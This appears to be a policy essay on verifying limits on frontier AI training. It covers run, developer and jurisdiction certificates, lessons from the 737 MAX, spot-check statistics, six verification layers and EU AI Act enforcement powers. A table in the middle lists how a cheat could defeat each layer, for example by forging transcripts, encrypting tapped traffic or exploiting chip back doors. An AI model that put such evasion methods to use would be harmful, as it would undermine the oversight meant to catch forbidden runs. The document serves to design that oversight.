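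Aviation has long divided approval in this way. In the United States, a type certificate covers an aircraft's design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build to that design, and an airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft. The approvals are separate because either a flawed design or poor manufacturing can make an aircraft unsafe.

A frontier training run is more like a new aircraft design than another aircraft built to an existing design. Approving a developer therefore justifies checking its small updates less often, but its new models should still be checked.

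### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

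Boeing had a financial reason to present its changes as small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. A House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees doing delegated work, in which 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

Delegation lets a small agency supervise a large industry, and the FAA could not easily have done all the work itself. But delegation depends on the company reporting changes that might cost it money. An AI developer that could label its own runs "routine" would face the same temptation. The regulator should decide which runs are routine, reopen its review after any material change, and give employees who certify runs on its behalf a way to reach it without going through their managers.

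It isn't enough for a regulator to take back final approval either. In 2019, the FAA itself began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new one in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the work. An inspector who sees only the finished product can miss a mistake in how it was made, and that is a good reason to check a model's training record as well as test its final weights.

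### Using one certificate to test another

Checking training runs at random can show whether audits work. Suppose two of an approved developer's 50 runs broke the rule, and the regulator checks ten of the 50 at random. With the detection rate in the example, the regulator has about a one-in-three chance of catching at least one violation. If an auditor had wrongly passed five such developers, these checks would have about an 87% chance of exposing it in a year. The regulator could then redo the auditor's other audits.

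Neither the developer nor the auditor should choose the ten runs. The regulator shouldn't blame the auditor for one unconfirmed flag, since even a fully compliant developer would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks.

In an agreement between states, the checks could be divided by how much they reveal. National regulators would audit developers, which involves seeing trade secrets. International inspectors would pick chips at random from each state's directory and check their logs, which reveals much less. They should choose the chips themselves rather than repeat the national inspectors' visits, because a dishonest regulator would plan those visits to avoid finding violations.

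The number of spot checks depends heavily on the size limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. By Shavit's formula and the earlier assumptions, a stock of a million chips would need about 76,000 checks a year at the lowest limit and 70 at the highest. Two of the proposals ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and license or monitor those above 10<sup>25</sup>. That would let a small international team enforce the ban while national regulators handle the licences.

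### Six layers of evidence

Adding certificates doesn't necessarily add evidence. If a run certificate and a developer audit both rely on the developer's own logs, one forged log defeats both.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each a separate way of getting evidence. Each layer should in principle be able to handle all of the verification on its own, from checking declared work to ruling out hidden data centres.

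| Layer | Evidence | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Exploit a flaw or a back door in the chip |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Encrypt the traffic or use links without taps |
| Physical sensors, combined with re-running | Power and other readings that should match the declared work | Forge a transcript or stay within the margin of error |
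| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Choose staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Keep the project isolated and watch everyone in it |

The layers differ greatly in cost and readiness. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, replacing four million insecure chips would cost $120 billion. Owners could add sensors and some network taps to existing chips, though taps that cover all the traffic would need redesigned hardware. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology.

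### When the layers are independent

Several of these layers are not independent, because what defeats one can make another easier to defeat, although Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent".

The three layers that rely on people are all weaker when fewer people know about a forbidden run. If a state confines the run to five trusted engineers, fewer people can report it, be interviewed about it or be recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Public contributor lists include 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But as AI systems take over more of the engineering, a forbidden project may need fewer people, which would weaken all three layers.

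Network taps and sensors may also share equipment. If both send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis, a cheat who compromised that cluster could defeat both.

The overlap is greatest for hidden data centres, since nobody can attach a tap or sensor to chips they haven't found. The technical layers then depend on tracking chips from the factory, or on locks inside the chips that block unapproved work. Baker and colleagues accept that these locks are only partly an extra safeguard, because inspectors must first find the factories and perhaps the older chips. If the inventory misses a batch, all three technical layers may miss it too.

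If each of six independent layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. That chance would fall to 75% if the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three that rely on people.

Layers can also reinforce each other. A state that wants to disable security features in its chips needs people to find a flaw, alter a design or open the hardware, and any of them might reveal the plan. A designer should therefore list the people, suppliers and equipment that each layer depends on, and spend first on a layer that shares few of them with the others.

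### What a failed check should trigger

The response to a failed check should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much damage waiting could do. The table lists a suggested first response for each level.

| | Training run | Developer | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous finding | Repeat the check on other hardware; pause the run only if serious harm could come first | Ask for an explanation, then investigate the team or system concerned | Raise it in a standing commission, then inspect the suspect site |
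| Refused inspection | Withhold the certificate and stop the run after a short deadline | Suspend approval, bar new large runs and impose a fine | Record a breach, tell the other members and presume a violation until the state gives access |
| Expired certificate | Keep the record of what ran; end permission to continue or release | Let existing services continue under closer monitoring, but allow no new large run | Add spot checks for a fixed period before any trade measures |

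Baker and colleagues propose an escalating series of responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier would ask for clarification, investigate one area more intensively, demand more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, ask the prover to switch off some or all of its clusters.

Repeating the check is the cheapest way to start. In the invented example, a second check of the 24 flagged runs would leave about four true flags and less than one false flag, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. But it would wrongly clear about one in ten of the real violations among those runs. The gain disappears if both checks make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different hardware and staff.

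Pausing every flagged run would cost far more. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, a week's pause of 16,384 chips costs about $5.5 million. Pausing all the compliant runs that the first check flagged would waste about $110 million. With an 18% chance that a flag is right, a pause pays for itself only if a real violation would do more than about $30 million of damage that week. A run that might help someone make a biological weapon could easily exceed that, but one that is slightly over a reporting threshold would not. (This ignores the value of the lost time to the developer, which may be much greater.)

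Waiting for certainty before pausing can be worse. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the aircraft wasn't fixed. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later. A verifier should decide in advance what level of risk triggers a pause, while no company or government is pressing for an exception.

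Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a prover can't get away with many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. The aim is sensible, but most first flags in the example are false, so penalizing each one would mainly punish compliant developers. Repeated flags are better evidence of a violation. If errors were independent, a compliant developer with 50 runs in a year would have only a 2% chance of four or more false flags. Four flags would justify a full investigation, but not a fine.

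An expired certificate isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and sometimes the verifier is at fault for the lapse. If the developer applied for renewal on time and the inspectors are late, the old certificate should continue for a limited period. Otherwise a regulator could shut down a company by not answering, and a rival state on an inspection panel could use the same kind of delay against a country.

Someone also has to decide who is responsible for violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that host governments and cloud companies should normally detect violations before an international verifier does, so their failure to report one could indicate complicity. That seems too harsh while detection is so difficult. OpenAI, for example, took until 20 July to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The verifier should hold a failure to report against a government or company only if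 it can show that they had evidence of the violation.

### The powers the EU already has

The European Commission can already take many of these steps against developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office began enforcing those rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Its main powers are these:

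- Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can request documents and information.
- Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code.
- Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may begin with a structured dialogue.
- Under *Article 101*, it can impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

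For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* also lets the Commission fine a developer for refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure, so it doesn't have to prove what the developer was hiding.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, at every level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal how the evaluators tested the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a violation.

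These powers are much better suited to examining a known model than to finding an unknown one. The regulation's list of what the Commission can access doesn't mention inspecting the developer's other chips. The Commission might be able to request a compute ledger as information, but it would then need a way to check it. Withdrawing a model from the market also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

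### Appeals

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the developer names in advance can normally see the full versions but can't share them with the developer. The Court of Justice can review any fine.

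The same arrangement could work for appeals about certificates, where the evidence may include another company's secrets or a detection method that cheaters would want to learn. It is less suitable for evidence from a foreign intelligence service, which might not trust any outsider the accused chose.

Twenty-one days is about a third of the example run's 64 days, so an appeal should not automatically suspend a safety measure. A fair rule would delay fines until the appeal ends but keep an urgent pause in force, provided the verifier has to justify it again every week or two. The quickest appeal for a technical dispute about one run is a re-run by a different laboratory.

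A pass shouldn't be final either. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. It generally has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. Developers would therefore have to keep training records for much longer than most models stay in use.

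Rival states have no court whose decisions they would reliably accept. Baker and colleagues cite a study of arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle ambiguities promptly. Such a commission can clear up honest mistakes, but it can't make a cheating state admit to cheating. The other state's last resort is to stop complying itself.

### A regulator that trusts its developers

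The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law (Ziosi et al.) describes a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. A regulator that starts from that position should mainly certify developers, because it expects most failures to be careless ones, which audits are fairly good at finding.

It would require a moderate-assurance audit of the leading companies, advance notice of large runs and billing records from cloud companies. It would also re-run samples from a few of the largest runs each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests using the counters already in chips for this kind of cooperative supervision, because they are the cheapest option and the weakest against cheating.

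This combination would miss a well-hidden training run. A regulator that accepts that risk should say so on the certificate and decide in advance what would end its trust. One confirmed false statement about compute would be a reasonable choice.

### A sceptical regulator

A regulator that suspects deliberate cheating should start with the chips. Moderate audits can't detect undisclosed training, so the regulator needs an inventory, a ledger and the legal power to inspect both without warning. It should check all of the largest runs and a random sample of the rest, and assign auditors itself instead of letting developers choose them.

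The computing would be affordable. Re-running 1% of the example run would take 512 H100s about three weeks and cost roughly $500,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Doing this for 20 large runs a year would cost about $10 million, not counting staff, storage and security. The regulator could recover this from companies in proportion to the compute they use, which would be easier on small developers than a flat fee.

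A certifier can use sensors to decide where to look, but it shouldn't withdraw a certificate because of a sensor reading. It should also protect and reward employees who report violations, since it can do that now, while better hardware may take years.

### Rival states

Rival states can't rely mainly on each other's domestic certificates, so each needs evidence that the other doesn't control.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty in which a joint technical body carries out verification, while the United States and China each run a separate effort based on their intelligence services. The joint body gives both countries everything it learns, so neither would have to rely on neutral inspectors alone. But third countries might hesitate to let in inspectors whose findings go directly to two foreign governments,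 so the treaty would need strict limits on what the joint body collects.

The first agreement should use a rule that is relatively easy to verify, such as a cap on the number of chips each side owns. New chips are the easiest to track, and counts, seals, interviews and intelligence are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that equipment should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear seals are, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic.

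Rules about what the chips may do should wait until both sides have tested taps, sensors and trusted clusters against people trying to defeat them. For these rules, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours a separate monitoring processor, sealed in with the AI chip, over the existing counters. Limits on research would be harder still to verify, since some research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including ways to monitor high-risk organisations as well as chips, but it ranks them by informal judgement rather than tests.

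Rival states could still use jurisdiction certificates when dealing with other countries. The United States and China could both accept one as evidence that a third country's regulator checks who rents its chips, and add spot checks of their own. Each would want the certificate to be accurate, because the other could hide a forbidden training run in a badly supervised country.
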